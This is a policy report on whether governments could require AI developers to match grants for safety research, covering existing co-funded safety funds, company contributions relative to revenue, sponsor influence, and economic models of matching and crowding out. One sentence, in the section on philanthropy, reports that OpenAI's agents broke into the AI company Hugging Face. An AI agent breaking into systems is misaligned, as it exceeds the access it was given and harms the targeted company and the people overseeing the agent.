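# Requiring AI developers to match grants for safety research

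## What a co-funding requirement is and why governments consider one

A co-funding requirement, or matching requirement, obliges a company to contribute a set amount for each dollar that a government or foundation provides. In AI policy, the companies are developers, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The money pays for safety research, meaning research on how to make AI systems behave as their makers intend, or how to measure and reduce the harm they can do. For example, a public fund might offer $100 million for safety research on condition that developers add $100 million. If they agree, researchers have $200 million to spend. Much of the difficulty with matching is that developers may have spent some of their $100 million on safety research anyway.

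### Terms

The match ratio is the amount of private money the rule requires for each unit of public money, which is one to one in this example. Seed money is the first public or philanthropic money in a fund, which the funder hopes will attract more. Developers can contribute cash or contribute in kind by providing computing time, access to their models, staff time or data. Someone has to estimate the monetary value of an in-kind contribution, and the developer usually knows more about that value than the funder does.

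Suppose developers would have spent $100 million on safety research next year without any rule, a figure called the counterfactual. Additionality is the spending that happens only because of the requirement. Developers can meet the requirement with new money or by relabelling, which means reporting existing or planned spending as the required contribution. Each response in the table satisfies a one-to-one match on paper.

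| Developers' response | Total safety spending | Relabelled | Additional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the planned programme and pay $100 million on top | $200 million | $0 | $100 million |
| Count half of the planned programme and pay $50 million on top | $150 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Count the whole planned programme | $100 million | $100 million | $0 |

The leverage ratio, the amount of private money reported per unit of public money, is one in every row. A fund that advertises a high leverage ratio has shown that private money was provided alongside its own, but not why.

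No one can observe what developers would have spent without the requirement, so a rule needs a baseline, the past or predicted level of spending above which a contribution counts as new. An incremental match is a requirement that only spending above the baseline can satisfy. A baseline can be too low or too high. For example, a rule might set the baseline at the $80 million developers spent last year. If they were already going to spend $100 million this year, $20 million of planned spending counts as new. If they were going to cut spending to $50 million, they have to add $30 million before any of their spending counts.

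Public money can also change private spending without a co-funding requirement. A developer that sees universities receive grants for work it had planned may drop the work and keep the money. Economists call this fall in private spending crowding out. The opposite, crowding in, happens when public spending makes private spending more attractive. For instance, grants may pay to train researchers whom a developer then hires for a larger programme of its own.

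### Four forms of the condition

"Developers must match the grant" can describe four quite different arrangements. They differ in whom the condition binds and in what a refusal costs.

Under recipient cost-sharing, the developer applies for the grant and pays part of the project's cost. The condition binds only a company that signs the grant agreement. A company that declines loses only the subsidy, which may not matter much to it. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, defines a "very large frontier developer" partly by AI-related development spending of at least $10 billion over three years. A $100 million grant is 1 per cent of that minimum. Companies that already plan a suitable project have the best reason to apply, but funding them adds the least new research.

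In a match for independent research, the government gives a grant to a university or non-profit laboratory and expects AI developers to fund the rest. The consequences of a developer's refusal depend on whether a statute requires developers to contribute. If one does, refusing is a breach, and the state can fine the company or use any other penalty the statute provides. Without a statute, the condition binds the researchers, who must find a willing company and lose the grant if every company declines.

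Governments can instead hold back seed money until developers have paid in. This restricts the government's own spending but doesn't oblige developers to pay. If they refuse, the research goes undone, which hurts researchers and the people the research would have protected. A government that thinks the work is urgent will therefore find it hard to keep withholding the money and be tempted to release it anyway. Where several developers could pay, each also has some reason to wait for another to pay first.

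In a top-up, by contrast, developers decide how much to give, if anything, and the government must then add to it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a voluntary scheme of this kind, a 25 per cent tax credit for developers' research on AI security and responsible development. If the credit covered every dollar of such research, a company that spent $100 million would get $25 million back. It would get the same amount even if it had already planned to do the research, unless the scheme credited only spending above a baseline.

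Of these arrangements only the match for independent research can compel an unwilling developer, and then only with a law behind it.

### Why developers may spend too little

Suppose five AI developers have 20 million customers each. A new method for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI models would cost $50 million to invent, however many customers it protects, and would save each developer that uses it $1 per customer in accidents and legal claims. The method is worth $100 million to the five companies together but only $20 million to any one of them, so none pays for it. Even a company large enough to profit from funding the method alone may prefer to wait for somebody else to do the work if rivals can read the published paper or hire the engineers. Economists call these benefits to others spillovers.

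Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that both standard grounds for public research grants are present in AI safety research. The costs are largely fixed and come up front, and competition lowers the return on them by shrinking each firm's share of output. Spillovers are also likely, because economists find more of them from intangible assets, such as algorithms, than from other kinds. But these grounds apply fully only to primary research, and Trout says much safety research is not primary. The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training technique that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer its later behaviour. Developers have refined it extensively because their products depend on it.

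The case for grants is stronger for exploratory work, such as attempts to build systems that are safe by design or that come with formally verifiable guarantees. Many experts doubt that refining present methods will be enough as systems grow more capable, and Trout notes that the relevant fields are young, which suggests that plenty of primary research remains to be done. Trout concludes that we should "strongly suspect" an undersupply of exploratory safety research, but infers this from theory and doesn't estimate the shortfall in dollars. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and argues mainly for compulsory insurance, so the concession that public grants "remain essential" does not simply serve the employer's interest.

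Harm to outsiders is a separate reason for underspending. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that more than 100 experts worked on, notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may lack sufficient incentive to invest in research that would reduce them. Its example is a system that makes non-consensual intimate images, whose victims suffer psychological and social harm that the product's cost does not reflect. The incentive weakens further when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. Competition adds to the problem because a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. The report's claims are hedged with "may" throughout, and it makes no policy recommendations, so it supports this explanation of underspending without favoring a particular remedy.

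The distinction between spillovers and harm to outsiders affects what a government should do. If copying by rivals were the only problem, the five companies in the example could split the $50 million cost among themselves, and the government would only need to help them coordinate. But if the method also spared the public $200 million in losses, the companies would receive none of that benefit. They would still reject any method that cost more than their joint gain of $100 million, even if its benefit to society exceeded its cost.

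### The case that developers already have reason to pay

Safer AI products sell better because companies hesitate to use unreliable systems for important work. Trout argues that a firm that solved hallucination, the tendency of language models to present invented claims as fact, would gain a substantial advantage over its competitors. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo that calls for more federal research funding, concedes that companies fix the failures that reduce their profits, such as a chatbot that serves customers badly. In some economic models, firms whose products are close substitutes may compete so hard on safety that they spend more on it than is efficient. A government that matched this kind of research would be paying for work that customers already fund through their purchases.

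The argument holds only where customers can see the difference and care about it. Customers have little evidence for judging how well a company guards against a very rare catastrophe, and preventing one does not reliably increase sales, particularly for a young company under pressure to raise revenue quickly. Kraprayoon names other gaps: the study of capabilities that emerge unexpectedly as models grow, the defence of AI infrastructure against hostile states, and failures that arise when many AI agents interact and no single company is clearly liable.

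It is harder to say how large these gaps are. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites news reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling future superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70 per cent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. The survey does not show a shortfall, because people can want more of something at any level of spending. However, when the question listed biased AI among its examples of safety research, the share who wanted more priority stayed the same, but fewer of them chose "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that research on catastrophic risks in particular is neglected. Evidence from older industries does not settle whether competition is to blame. One early study found that more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, but later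 work contradicted it.

Both sides can be right about different research, so it matters a great deal how the rule defines what a match may pay for. Trout writes that investment in safety is hard to separate from improvements in product quality. Existing accounting categories would not help much. The U.S. House of Representatives bill combines security and evaluation with training and fine-tuning in a single total for AI-related development expenditures. A matching rule that accepted work on everyday reliability would be easy for developers to satisfy and would add little to what the market already provides.

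### Why share the bill

A government that believes safety research is underfunded could pay for all of it, but taxpayers would then cover a risk that commercial products create, and public money could displace what companies would otherwise spend. Money alone also can't buy some of what researchers need. Leading companies hold internal systems more capable than anything they have released, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and independent researchers often lack the computing power to study how such models are developed. A developer's contribution in kind can therefore be worth more to a project than the same amount in cash. For this reason, Kraprayoon proposes a voluntary consortium to which companies would give model access and computing credits. In return, they would get publicly funded researchers working on their problems, early access to results and full commercial rights.

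Governments could instead impose a levy, a compulsory charge on companies that funds a stated purpose. A levy raises money whether or not developers cooperate, and it lets the state choose the researchers. Developers could not avoid paying by relabelling existing work, although they could still cut their own safety budgets afterwards. But a legislature has to pass a levy. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported in October 2026 that Congress had yet to pass a federal AI law, and that American policy relied mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders. Attaching a condition to a grant is a smaller step. Kraprayoon thinks agencies could begin the proposed research programme under existing powers by redirecting 5 to 10 per cent of their present AI research funds. Those grants could presumably include a cost-sharing clause, which would bind only the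 companies that wanted the money.

Compulsory insurance, Trout's preferred remedy, would also make developers share the cost of safety research. If the law required them to insure against catastrophe through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, they would in effect be funding a joint venture on safety research. Trout admits that such an insurer could not be expected to fund speculative new ways of building AI that had no bearing on its policyholders' existing products. The spillover argument is strongest for that kind of exploratory research, so much of the case for grants would remain even if insurance were compulsory.

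A company that pays for part of a research project may also want a say in the work. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* cites Enron's collapse to argue that financial dependence undermines oversight. It proposes that developers pay into a common fund, because philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support the assessments. The proposal concerns outside assessments of AI models, but the concern about financial dependence applies equally to a laboratory that must find a corporate sponsor before it can receive a public grant.

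### No binding duty so far

As of late November 2026, no known law in force requires AI developers to match grants for safety research. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most capable models. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), these laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists two more California statutes, which set up a voluntary scheme of accredited auditors and a register of people who audit AI. Neither statute requires developers to undergo an audit or fund research.

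The federal proposals would make developers spend money on safety compliance and outside checks. The FRONTIER Act would have large developers hire an independent auditor every year. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has circulated its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists duties including testing, published safety plans and regular review by outside evaluators, but no research match. The summary of the planned SAFE AI Act, which three members of Congress released on 19 November, doesn't include one either (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). California's proposed Frontier AI Safety Act comes closest to a funding duty. It would reserve a percentage of each major developer's research for safety, with no public grant to match, according to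 KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). Developers have so far contributed voluntarily to shared research funds such as the UK government's Alignment Project.

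## Safety research funds that AI developers have paid into

AI developers have voluntarily helped pay for outside research on AI risks since at least 2019. No partner in these funds has announced a payment that depended on another partner's, so the funds don't directly test a matching requirement. They are still the best evidence of what companies will give without being required to, and in what form.

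### The Alignment Project

In July 2025 the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that assesses advanced AI models, launched the Alignment Project to fund research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026), the project began with over £15 million from a coalition that included British and Canadian research bodies, philanthropies, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and four other partners joined, and another £12 million brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The institute gave no separate figures for Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, so outsiders cannot work out the developers' combined share.

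OpenAI contributed a $7.5 million grant, according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* (2026). Researchers can also receive cloud computing and credits for using AI models, which the published total does not separate from cash. The money seems to be held in more than one account, since Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reports that a programme run by the research organisation CIFAR paid for four Canadian researchers' projects as part of the coalition.

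The AI Security Institute, which ran the selection, received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, and its staff worked with those applicants on their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects won grants of £50,000 to £1 million. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit that is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Others went to economists at Yale and MIT, who are applying the theory of rules and incentives to the control of AI, and to researchers at Stanford, who are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Trout expects the market to undersupply exploratory work of this kind.

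A second round has not opened as planned. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* said in February 2026 that one would open that summer, and the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* gave the same expected date in March. By August, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 but expected to offer other academic grants. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* reported in October that the government had promised the institute an extra £120 million. That is more than four times the Alignment Project's total, so the institute could probably afford another round without money from the developers, who have no duty to pay again.

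### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. In October 2023 they and several philanthropic partners set up a fund of more than $10 million, according to the forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The partners include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The forum gives one total for companies and philanthropists together.

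The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, administered the fund at first. For the first round, in April 2024, it invited particular researchers to study ways of testing models for dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* limited the money to research on deployed versions of models, so researchers could not use it to study the more capable systems that companies keep for internal use.

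The second round was an open competition. In late 2024 the fund called for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI-generated content and the evaluation of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (2025) listed 11 grantees, chosen from over 100 applicants, who received a little more than $5 million in all. By then the Meridian Institute was closing down and the forum had taken over managing the fund. This means the companies' own association manages a fund that was supposed to support independent evaluation of their models. The forum plans to spend what remains on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles to safety research.

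### Computing instead of cash

In October 2026 companies promised far larger contributions, though none in cash. The UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The government will provide £100 million, OpenAI £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support, according to the announcement text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026). Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, notes that the government didn't say when the lab would start or over what period it would spend its £100 million.

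The lab's nominal leverage ratio is up to two to one, twice that of a one-to-one match. But the government did not say that its money depended on the companies' credits, or the reverse. Anthropic promised "up to" £100 million, so it could give much less without breaking its promise. The credits may also cost the companies less than their stated value.

It is debatable whether the lab will do safety research. A new vaccine could limit the harm from a pathogen designed with the help of AI, but developing it would teach researchers little about how to make AI models behave as intended. If a matching rule accepted such work, a developer could satisfy it by giving medical researchers free use of its ordinary products.

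The chipmaker Nvidia made a similar offer ten days earlier. It pledged computing worth $50 million a year for five years to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents, according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. Nvidia supplies AI developers and is not the kind of company a matching rule for developers would target, but its pledge raises the same questions. Nvidia says most of the computing will go to the wider British safety research community and a portion to Imperial College London and two laboratories, BOLD and SOFAIR. Researchers will get it through Nvidia's cloud partners, so the gift also brings those partners users.

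UKRI, the UK's public research funder, had already promised BOLD an initial £8 million or so. BOLD aims to find ways of building AI that are more efficient, more open and better aligned with human needs, which goes well beyond safety. Nvidia says that researchers must use its computing for safety and security work, but it may be hard to say which experiments qualify in a laboratory that is redesigning AI from the ground up.

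### The National Science Foundation's partnerships

In 2019, Amazon and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of university research in computing, agreed to each provide up to $10 million over three years for research on fairness in AI, such as how to detect and correct bias in automated decisions. The equal shares resemble a one-to-one match, but Amazon contributed voluntarily. The NSF selected the projects through its usual peer review.

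In 2023 the NSF and Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, started a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. It funds research on how to guarantee that systems that learn from data will stay within safe limits, which is closer to what most AI developers mean by safety research. The outside money came from philanthropists, so a public agency can evidently find a partner for safety research other than the companies whose products the researchers study, at least for a programme of this size.

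### How large the contributions are

The sums are small for the companies involved. At the exchange rate of late October, £100 million was about $134 million. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion (thezvi, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, citing Bloomberg), which would come to $67.2 billion over four such quarters. OpenAI told its backers that its annualised revenue (a recent month's sales extended over a year) was close to $50 billion at the end of September (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*, 2026).

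| Contribution | Amount | Annualised revenue | Share of one year's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI to the Alignment Project | $7.5 million | $50 billion | 7.5 ÷ 50,000 = 0.015% |
| OpenAI to the AI Biosecurity Lab | $134 million in credits | $50 billion | 134 ÷ 50,000 = 0.27% |
| Anthropic to the AI Biosecurity Lab | up to $134 million in credits and support | $67.2 billion | 134 ÷ 67,200 = 0.20% |

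At $50 billion a year, OpenAI takes in $7.5 million in about 80 minutes. The comparison is slightly unfair because OpenAI made the grant in February, when it was probably earning less. Earlier reports put its annualised revenue near $70 billion, but apparently included gross revenue from partnerships with other companies. The percentages for the lab count each company's whole contribution as one year's spending. If the companies spread their credits over five years, the annual shares would fall to about 0.05 per cent for OpenAI and 0.04 per cent for Anthropic.

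A fixed contribution also becomes a smaller share of a company's revenue as the company grows. If the four companies had split the AI Safety Fund's first $10 million equally, with nothing from the philanthropists, Anthropic would have paid $2.5 million. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash* (2026) gives Anthropic's 2023 revenue as $41 million, so the payment would have been 6 per cent of that year's revenue. It would have been only 0.05 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion. A matching requirement would have the same weakness if it set contributions by the amount of seed money, regardless of company size.

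These figures do not cover the companies' total spending on safety. OpenAI says that it invests heavily in its own alignment research, and a company could reasonably prefer to fund internal work because its staff have access to its most advanced models. Still, the percentages show that both companies could have afforded to give several times as much.

### What the companies would have given anyway

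OpenAI's announcement doesn't show whether its $7.5 million was additional or already in its budget for outside researchers. The original partners had committed over £15 million by July 2025, seven months before OpenAI joined, so they were evidently willing to go ahead without its money. It is more plausible that the public money influenced OpenAI, which explained its choice partly by pointing out that the AI Security Institute already had a grant-making process under way and a large pool of proposals that experts had reviewed. By finding and judging proposals, which a company would otherwise have to do itself, the government may have attracted some of OpenAI's money, though OpenAI might have given the same amount to universities directly.

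The grant probably did make a difference to the researchers. OpenAI says its money let the coalition fund more of the projects it had approved. The average award was about £450,000 (£27 million ÷ 60), so £5.6 million would pay for roughly 12 projects. Without OpenAI's money, those projects would have gone unfunded unless another donor had stepped in. But the grant would not have increased OpenAI's total spending on safety research if the company had cut other grants to make room for it.

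The AI Biosecurity Lab is harder to judge because the government and the companies announced their contributions together. The government may have offered £100 million to attract the companies, or the companies may have offered credits first and ministers added money to make a larger announcement. Without the lab, the companies might have given the credits to other biologists. OpenAI is supplying model access through its own programme, Rosalind Biodefense, so it may have already intended to offer part of its contribution.

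Estimating additionality requires knowing what each company spent on outside safety research in earlier years and what it had budgeted before the negotiations began. The funds' announcements include neither figure. Funders sometimes ask applicants for research that would not happen without their money, as the AI Security Institute does in the *AISI Challenge Fund*, a separate grant scheme. But this condition applies to researchers' projects. To show that its contribution to a fund was additional, a company would have to disclose its budget.

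### What a company gets for its money

OpenAI states that its grant to the Alignment Project did not "influence the existing process" for selecting projects. The timetable supports this. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) set a target of 5 to 19 November 2025 for telling applicants the decisions, three months before OpenAI announced the grant. If the institute kept to that schedule, reviewers had finished most of their work before the grant was public, although private talks could have begun earlier. The winning projects, whose subjects range from computational complexity to economic theory, also don't seem chosen to improve a company's next product.

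A donor can have influence without choosing projects. The AI Security Institute assesses the models of companies that pay into its fund and presumably wants them to pay again, which gives it a reason to avoid offending them, though there is no evidence that it has softened an assessment. The £5.6 million is small beside the institute's extra £120 million of public money. The institute probably depends on developers more for what it calls "priority access to top models" than for money, and it would need that access even without their grants.

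The legal scholar Yochai Benkler criticised the NSF's programme with Amazon in a 2019 *Nature* essay, *Don't let industry write the rules for AI*. He accepted that the NSF would use its normal peer review, but argued that Amazon still had ways to promote projects that suited it, and that the NSF was lending the company its legitimacy for a sum equal to 0.03 per cent of Amazon's research and development spending. The NSF said that Amazon provided part of the money and took no part in selecting proposals. This addresses the charge that Amazon could pick the winners, but not Benkler's objection that public research should counterbalance research that companies pay for. If he is right, a matching requirement would make the problem worse, because it would give every publicly funded project a corporate sponsor.

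Donors have more control over a fund's terms than over individual awards. For example, the AI Safety Fund's rule about deployed models excluded the companies' unreleased systems, regardless of who the reviewers were. Credits also limit researchers' choices. A laboratory can use OpenAI's model credits to run experiments on OpenAI's models, but not to pay a biologist or test a competitor's system.

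A company may also learn about results early. Researchers who take Anthropic's technical support at the AI Biosecurity Lab will probably discuss unfinished work with Anthropic's staff. The Alignment Project offers less of this advantage because its researchers get support mainly from the AI Security Institute's scientists. OpenAI can still gain from the research once it is public. The company says that independent teams are better placed than developers to do many kinds of research, and that their ideas would matter if today's main methods stopped working. Its $7.5 million contribution helped pay for 60 attempts to find such ideas.

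The clearest benefit is to a company's reputation. OpenAI supplied a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, yet the government put OpenAI and Microsoft in the headline of its announcement, and the deputy prime minister called their support "invaluable". Some of the attention was less welcome, as when Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) mentioned "questions over digital sovereignty" in its headline, meaning a country's control over the technology it relies on.

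Contracts can limit some of a sponsor's influence over research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI committed $2 million to research on AI and children, under terms that let the research teams control their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings. Such terms prevent a sponsor from suppressing results, but the sponsor can still fund only the questions it likes. To prevent that, a fund needs people outside the company to set the topics, as the Health Effects Institute does with money from car makers and the US government.

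Philanthropy also has some ties to the companies. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next wave of philanthropic money, about $40 billion a year, depends on two stock-market listings. Charities that expect to be funded by the proceeds have an interest in high share prices for AI companies, even if no company can tell them what to study.

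Governments can avoid the problem by paying for the research themselves. Canada and Germany are backing LawZero with C$300 million, several times the Alignment Project's total. LawZero also has a grant from the Alignment Project, which is funded by a coalition that includes OpenAI and Anthropic. But the project's grants are capped at £1 million, so LawZero could lose that money without having to change its research.

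## How a developer responds to a matching condition

Economic theory predicts how a company with given aims will change its spending when a government offers it a grant, a match or a threshold, though it can't supply the budget figures missing from the funds' announcements. The terms of the offer matter far more than the amount. In the example below, 50 of public money raises total research spending by as little as 5 or as much as 129, depending on the terms.

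### The standard model

A public good is something that many people can benefit from at once, whoever paid for it. Published safety research is close to one because it also benefits people who didn't fund it. *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income* (Warr, 1983) models a group of people who each divide their income between private purchases and voluntary contributions to a single public good. They care about the total amount of the good but not about who pays for it.

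Warr then moved income from some contributors to others. In the model, the total contributed stays exactly the same, even though some people give away more of an extra dollar than others do. Each person's contribution rises or falls by as much as their income does, so nobody's private purchases change. The proof uses the fact that a contributor's private purchases depend only on prices and the total supply of the public good. When Warr adds up everyone's budgets, the individual incomes drop out and only their sum remains, which redistribution doesn't change.

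A tax on contributors that pays for the same public good is also a redistribution, so they cut their gifts by the amount of the tax. The government has then replaced private money with public money without increasing the total. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020), a review of the later literature, describes the underlying logic as people finding it best to undo what the government did.

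The result holds only if everyone affected by the redistribution already contributes and nobody loses more than they were giving, because a gift cannot fall below zero. In *On the private provision of public goods*, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) showed under very weak assumptions that the model has a single equilibrium, and that large redistributions change the supply of the public good because they change who contributes.

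### One firm with a budget of 1,000

The same model works for a single firm facing a government. Let w be the money that the firm could spend either on safety research or on anything else. It spends g on safety research and keeps w − g for other purposes. Public money pays for a further amount T of research, which comes from taxpayers outside the firm. The firm chooses g to maximise

(1 − a) ln(w − g) + a ln(g + T)

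where ln is the natural logarithm, which makes each extra dollar matter less the more the firm already has. The number a, between 0 and 1, measures how much the firm cares about research relative to everything else it could buy. It needn't reflect altruism. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which models an AI provider and the companies that build on its system, the provider pays for safety because unsafe models cost those companies money, so they will pay higher access fees for a safer one.

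At the best choice of g, the last dollar does the firm as much good in research as it would elsewhere:

(1 − a) / (w − g) = a / (g + T)

Rearranging gives the firm's spending and the total:

g = aw − (1 − a)T

g + T = a(w + T)

In the second line, the firm treats the public money as part of its own budget. It wants a fixed share, a, of the combined sum to go to research, and counts the government's spending towards that share.

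Now let w be 1,000 and a be 0.1, with all amounts in millions of dollars. Without a grant, the firm spends 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 on research. If the government spends 50 on research unconditionally, the firm spends 100 − 0.9 × 50 = 55. Total research spending is then 105, so the government's 50 adds only 5. The other 45 in effect goes to the firm to spend on products, salaries or dividends.

Suppose the government attaches a one-to-one match and lets the firm count existing spending. The firm has to show that it spends 50. It was going to spend 55, so it meets the condition without spending more, and the total is still 105. The leverage ratio is 55 ÷ 50 = 1.1, which looks respectable even though the scheme caused the firm to cut its research by nearly half.

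Under a top-up, the government adds 50 cents for each dollar the firm spends, so total research is 1.5g. The firm spends 100 and the government adds 50, which makes 150. This is 45 more than under the unconditional grant, for the same public cost. The firm spends the same amount as it would have with no scheme, so the top-up neither crowds out its spending nor crowds in more.

Finally, the government can offer 50 on condition that the firm spends at least 150. If the firm refuses, it spends 100 and total research is 100. If it accepts, it has 850 left for other purposes and total research is 200. The firm compares

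refuse: 0.9 ln 900 + 0.1 ln 100 = 6.583

accept: 0.9 ln 850 + 0.1 ln 200 = 6.601

and accepts. It would go on accepting as the government raised the threshold, up to about 179, where the two sides are equal.

| Offer | Firm spends | Public spends | Total | Worth to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grant | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Unconditional grant of 50 | 55 | 50 | 105 | 50 |
| Grant of 50, match met from existing spending | 55 | 50 | 105 | 50 |
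| Top-up of 50 cents per dollar | 100 | 50 | 150 | 41 |
| Grant of 50 if the firm spends at least 150 | 150 | 50 | 200 | 18 |
| Grant of 50 if the firm spends at least 179 | 179 | 50 | 229 | about 0 |

The last column gives the increase in its own budget that the firm would value as much as the offer. An unconditional grant is worth 50 in cash to the firm, and the offers that produce more research are worth less. A developer free to lobby over the terms should therefore argue for a match that its existing spending can meet. *Pareto Improvement through Unilateral Matching of Public Good Contributions* (2014) reaches a harsher result for two parties that both contribute to a public good. When one matches the other's contributions, the matching party gains and the other ends up worse off, unless the matching party can commit itself in advance.

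The threshold looks like the best bargain for the public, but the government has to know the firm well to set it. If a were 0.08 instead of 0.1, the firm would spend 80 without a grant and would refuse any threshold much above 150. If the government had guessed 0.1 and asked for 179, the firm would refuse and total spending would be 80. With the top-up, the government doesn't have to guess a. At 0.08, the firm would still spend 80 and the government would add 40.

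### When subsidies raise the total

The top-up did well in an example with one firm and a convenient formula. *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?* (Andreoni and Bergstrom, 1996) proves a much more general result. In its model, any number of people contribute to a public good, the government refunds a fraction of each contribution, and taxes on the same people pay for the refunds. The 50-cent top-up is equivalent to a refund of one third, because instead of giving 100 and having 50 added, the firm could give 150 and get 50 back. If people would buy more of both the private and the public good if they were richer, a higher refund always increases the total supply of the public good.

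The proof assumes that the refund rises but the total does not, and derives a contradiction. Contributing has become cheaper, so if contributors still want no more of the public good than before, each must have become poorer in effect and must be consuming less privately. In the model, money not consumed privately can only go to the public good, so the total must have risen, which contradicts the assumption.

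The theorem applies to the total and does not guarantee that contributors' own net spending rises. It holds only if no contributor pays the whole tax bill. If the firm in the example had to fund its entire refund, contributing would be no cheaper than before and the total would stay at 100. If it funded half and outsiders funded the rest, the total would be 120.

Other economists, including Andreoni himself in 1988, had reached the opposite conclusion, that contributors neutralise subsidies. Andreoni and Bergstrom trace the disagreement to what the government promises to hold fixed. In their model, the government promises to contribute either nothing or an amount that doesn't depend on anybody's choices, and adjusts taxes to cover the refunds. In the 1988 model, the government fixes taxes, pays the refunds out of them and spends the remainder directly on the public good.

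The second arrangement resembles that of a public agency with a fixed budget. Suppose the agency has 50 for safety research. It offers the firm 50 cents per dollar and gives the rest to universities. Each extra dollar from the firm raises the top-up by 50 cents and cuts the universities' funding by 50 cents, so total research rises by only one dollar. The firm therefore responds as it would to an unconditional grant. It spends 55, the agency adds 27.5 and gives universities 22.5, and the total is 105. To get 150, the agency would have to return the unused money or spend it on something the firm doesn't value.

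Neutrality also fails when taxes are large. Suppose the government pays for research with a levy on the firm. A levy of 50 leaves the firm with 950, of which it spends another 50 on research, so the total is still 100. Any levy up to 100 has the same result, because the firm cuts its own spending by the full amount of the levy. A levy of 120 raises the total to 120, because the firm can cut only the 100 it would have spent voluntarily. By this reasoning, a levy on developers adds research only to the extent that it exceeds their present safety budgets.

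Andreoni and Bergstrom conclude that a government can find a scheme to get more of a public good if it wants to. They admit that they modelled only a single round, and that repetition leaves room for "lingering doubts", since contributors may learn over the years to anticipate and offset one another. These doubts could apply to a matching condition, because developers and governments would presumably deal with each other every budget year.

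### The commitment problem

The threshold of 150 worked because the firm believed it would lose the grant if it refused. If the firm instead expects the government to spend the 50 on safety research either way, it can refuse the condition and spend 55 itself, bringing total research to 105. Refusing is then worth 50 to the firm, while accepting is worth only 18. The firm therefore refuses, and it would refuse any threshold above 55.

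The firm has good reason to expect the government to release the seed money even if the firm refuses to match it, because governments find it hard to keep withholding such money. Once the firm has refused and settled on spending 55, total research is 55 if the government withholds the money and 105 if it releases it.

Song (2007), in *Essays on Public Good Contribution*, models the "corporate challenge gift", in which a large donor promises a big sum if the public gives at least a certain amount. If the donor knows everyone's preferences and can commit to the plan, contributions reach the efficient level, where no change in the amount of the public good could help one person without hurting another. Song also reports Andreoni's observation that real donors seldom withdraw the money when a campaign falls short. They extend the deadline, help the charity, or take back only part of the gift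 and offer the challenge again at a more realistic level.

Governments also have a mixed record of keeping commitments. Boadway, Song and Tremblay (2006), in *Commitment and Matching Contributions to Public Goods*, warn against taking commitment for granted, citing unkept aid pledges and unkept promises under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Using a formula of the same form as the one above, they show that two countries can reach an efficient outcome if each binds itself to match the other's contributions. One country's commitment can be enough if it may promise an amount that depends on what the other gives. Their examples are of countries breaking promises to pay, whereas a government that sets a matching condition must keep a promise not to pay, which may be harder when researchers are waiting for the money.

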